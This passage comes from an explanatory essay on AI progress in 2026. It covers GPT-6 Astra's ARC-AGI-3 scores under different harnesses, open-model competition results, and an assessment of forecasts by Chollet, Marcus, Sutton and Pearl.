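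When GPT-6 Astra came out on 2 September, ARC Prize therefore tested it both ways on the 55 semi-private games, which are harder than the public ones. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize calls the version with OpenAI's settings the "provider adapter".

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
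| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no private reasoning as with a little, probably because a model with no private reasoning has to reason in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. With the adapter, the amount of reasoning made little difference.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored in July. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the two figures came from different harnesses. With the standard harness, which had produced Sol's 7.8%, Astra scored 62.7%. Sol's score was also not the highest in July, since Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% later that month.

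Constantin's title goes too far, though. OpenAI's settings had raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score only to 38.3%, even on the easier public games. Astra scored 99.9% on harder games with similar settings, so most of that difference came from the model.

Testing with the adapter gives a fairer comparison with people, who could remember their earlier moves, and is closer to what OpenAI's customers use. But the standard harness is at least as informative about brittleness. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning, so removing it is a distribution shift that leaves the games unchanged. A model that adapted well would write down everything it needed before its reasoning was removed. Astra did this only partly, and its successors have the same weakness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% with an adapter and 70.3% without, and that Gemini 4 Argon scores 97.5% and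 49.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%.

### What Astra wrote down

Astra used its own shorthand in the notes it carried forward. In a game about adjusting coloured mechanisms, one plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for colours. Another note listed the coordinates of the button for each operation. In a different game, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" meant that on turn 5 the player was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. ARC Prize had seen other models take similar notes, but Astra's were more precise and contained more information.

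When another harness let Astra run code in a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, a second for combat and a third to predict how patrols moved. It then wrote a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen, a check that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had mostly lacked.

With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to need far more exploration than people, even in games they completed. It now reports that once a leading model has worked out the rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as people.

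Despite this efficiency, the run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid people $13 to $18 a game. Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence would not necessarily rank Astra above people, because it divides by experience, and Astra had already learned from an enormous amount of text and code before it started playing. The ARC-AGI-3 score counts only what happens once play begins.

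### Open models in the December competition

The rules of the annual ARC Prize competition require open-source programs that run without internet access, which excludes Astra and all other models available only online.

The results came out on 4 December 2026. Yi-Chia Chen's system won the ARC-AGI-2 contest by solving 91.25% of the hidden puzzles, up from 24% for the previous year's winner. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) calls this the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. Faisal reports that four teams passed the 85% required for the prize and that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. Nobody has yet claimed the $700,000 Grand Prize for ARC-AGI-3.

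*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a highly ranked entry that used an open Chinese language model, compressed for the ARC-AGI-3 games to fit on a single graphics card. For ARC-AGI-2, several agents wrote programs to transform the grids and tested them on the examples, and another agent revised their answers. For ARC-AGI-3, the agent tried a few actions at a time and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts. The system scored 87.22% and 75.56% on the two public leaderboards. Frieder found no single component that explained the results.

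These scores show that the ability doesn't require a secret model or huge computing power at the time of use. They are weaker evidence of general adaptability, because the entrants built their systems for these two tests. Some general-purpose models still have trouble moving from one test to the other. In November, Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. The ARC-AGI-3 games also require a long memory, so the difference isn't purely a failure to generalise, but a buyer who had seen only the first score would have overestimated the model's adaptability.

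### How the forecasts fared

ARC Prize called Astra's result a milestone and a sharp step up in ability, but denied that it amounted to general intelligence. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and no element of chance, and nothing moves while the player is thinking. ARC Prize had already said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, so it did not invent this caveat in response to the result. The caveat is also a sensible defence against the first-step fallacy.

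Its own forecasts were less accurate. The April paper had said that machines capable of highly efficient adaptation, at least of the kind that leads to major innovations, were "still well outside our reach". Chollet had guessed that a leading model would master the games in about a year, depending on how hard developers targeted them, but it took just over five months. The April paper also argued that models reason well only where their training gave them enough knowledge, and the games were supposed to need almost none. Astra's success counts against this argument unless OpenAI had trained it on many similar games, which outsiders can't determine from the score.

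The paper correctly predicted that the best ideas from special harnesses would become ordinary features of commercial models. Chollet's older view of pretraining has also held up, since the paper reports that as of March 2026 the latest language models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 when they answered without reasoning.

Marcus responded to Astra in a post titled "Hot take on GPT-6 Astra", which gleem quotes in *On Progress Toward AGI* on the website Physics Forums. He thought the model looked "pretty impressive" and was probably a genuine advance. He had argued for symbolic models of the world for nearly a decade, and he found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product was building them, though he needed to see more. Before Astra, he had written that OpenAI had "accidentally vindicated neurosymbolic AI", which combines neural networks with symbols.

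Marcus has a good case on one point. With the standard harness, Astra could carry its plans forward only in its visible notes, so it probably relied on the rules it had written there. Those rules had variables for objects and positions, as he had wanted. Smaller projects also support combining networks with symbols. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a solver without any neural network that solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with the network that had won in 2025, the solver reached 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard.

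But Marcus had expected people to have to add the symbols. Astra came up with its notation during play, apparently without anyone designing it. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) reports his view in December 2025 that language models were not delivering the promised revolution and probably never would. Nine months later, one of them did something he admired. He can reply that Astra is no longer a mere language model, but then his forecast ruled out much less than it seemed to.

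In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander observed in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* that the flaws Marcus listed kept disappearing in newer models. Marcus agreed that newer models were more likely to answer any given question correctly, but saw no reason to think that the underlying problem had gone away. The way to settle this is to make small changes to tasks that a model has mastered, as Vicarious did with Breakout. The ARC games do this to some extent, because each level changes the layout and often adds a rule, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on them. However, it still missed a few families of easy questions in Humanity's First Exam.

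Sutton's essay fits the events of 2026 well, because a method that people had designed was better for a while and then a more general one caught up. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) described a harness called Schema, which required a model to write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against everything it had seen, and plan with it. Without changing the models, Schema reached 99% on the public games using Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Opus 4.8 alone had scored 4.79% on them with the standard harness. Less than two months later, Astra did as well on harder games without the special procedure.

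The claim that "scaling did it" is less clear. OpenAI's score with the standard harness rose from 0.2% with GPT-5.4 in March to 62.7% with GPT-6 Astra in September. More computing, better training and new kinds of practice tasks could all have contributed, and the scores don't show how much each one did. The evidence supports Sutton's general claim about learning and search much better than it supports the narrower claim that making models larger was enough.

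Pearl's argument still holds, but it rules out less than many readers assumed. It limits what a program can learn from records it had no part in making. A player of ARC-AGI-3 presses a key and sees what changes, which is an experiment, so Astra could get the kind of evidence that the hotel's records lack. Astra had also learned from a great deal of text in which people describe causes and report experiments. Both facts are consistent with Pearl's argument, but readers who inferred from it that systems trained on data would never learn to experiment were wrong.

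### Adaptation during use

In 2026 several researchers argued that the missing ingredient was the ability to keep learning during use, rather than symbols or size. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, as MYCIN's rules did until somebody edited them. If a new situation differs from all the old ones, the system has to learn something on the spot. The main successes on ARC fit this view: test-time training in 2024, long reasoning in o3, and Astra's running notes.

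*Tycho* (2026) describes this kind of learning at two speeds. During a game, the agent writes down a testable model of the rules and chooses actions partly to check it. Between games, it looks for faults in its own harness, such as information it failed to keep, and changes the harness for future runs. At both speeds, the agent records what happened, turns the record into a definite hypothesis, and tests it before relying on it.

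The slower kind of learning is still unreliable. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) had leading models build a harness for ARC-AGI-3, try it on five games and revise it twice. The researchers then tested every version on twenty other games. Over 27 attempts, the two revisions together added an average of 2.8 points. The margin of error ran from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 7.4, so there may have been no improvement. Some harnesses were excellent from the start, but a good first version did not guarantee that the next would be better, or even as good.

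Models have recently got better at learning from practice within a single task. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou reports on an Epoch AI test in which models play the same board game ten times. Two versions of Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first to improve substantially from one game to the next. Repeated play is closer to how a person learns a job than a single attempt at an unfamiliar puzzle is, though the test still covers only one game with clear results.

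Training a network to adapt does not guarantee that it will adapt correctly. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn challenged advocates of neural networks to explain why anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni seemed to have an answer. They trained a network on a stream of small invented languages until it could learn a new one from a few examples. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026) tested this method more strictly, for instance by putting a word before its object when it had always come after. It concludes that the method does not guarantee that a network will combine parts systematically, even for languages within the range of its training, and that the challenge remains open. These networks are tiny compared with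 Astra, so the result is a reason for caution about the method but does not measure how current models perform.

Adaptation also depends on the feedback a system gets from its surroundings. An ARC game shows the result of every action immediately, and a wrong move loses a few points. The Michigan hospital had to study thousands of past stays to find out how rarely its sepsis alarm gave a useful warning. A driverless car can't learn what a row of cones means by driving through it several times, so it has to detect that it can't interpret the cones before it acts.
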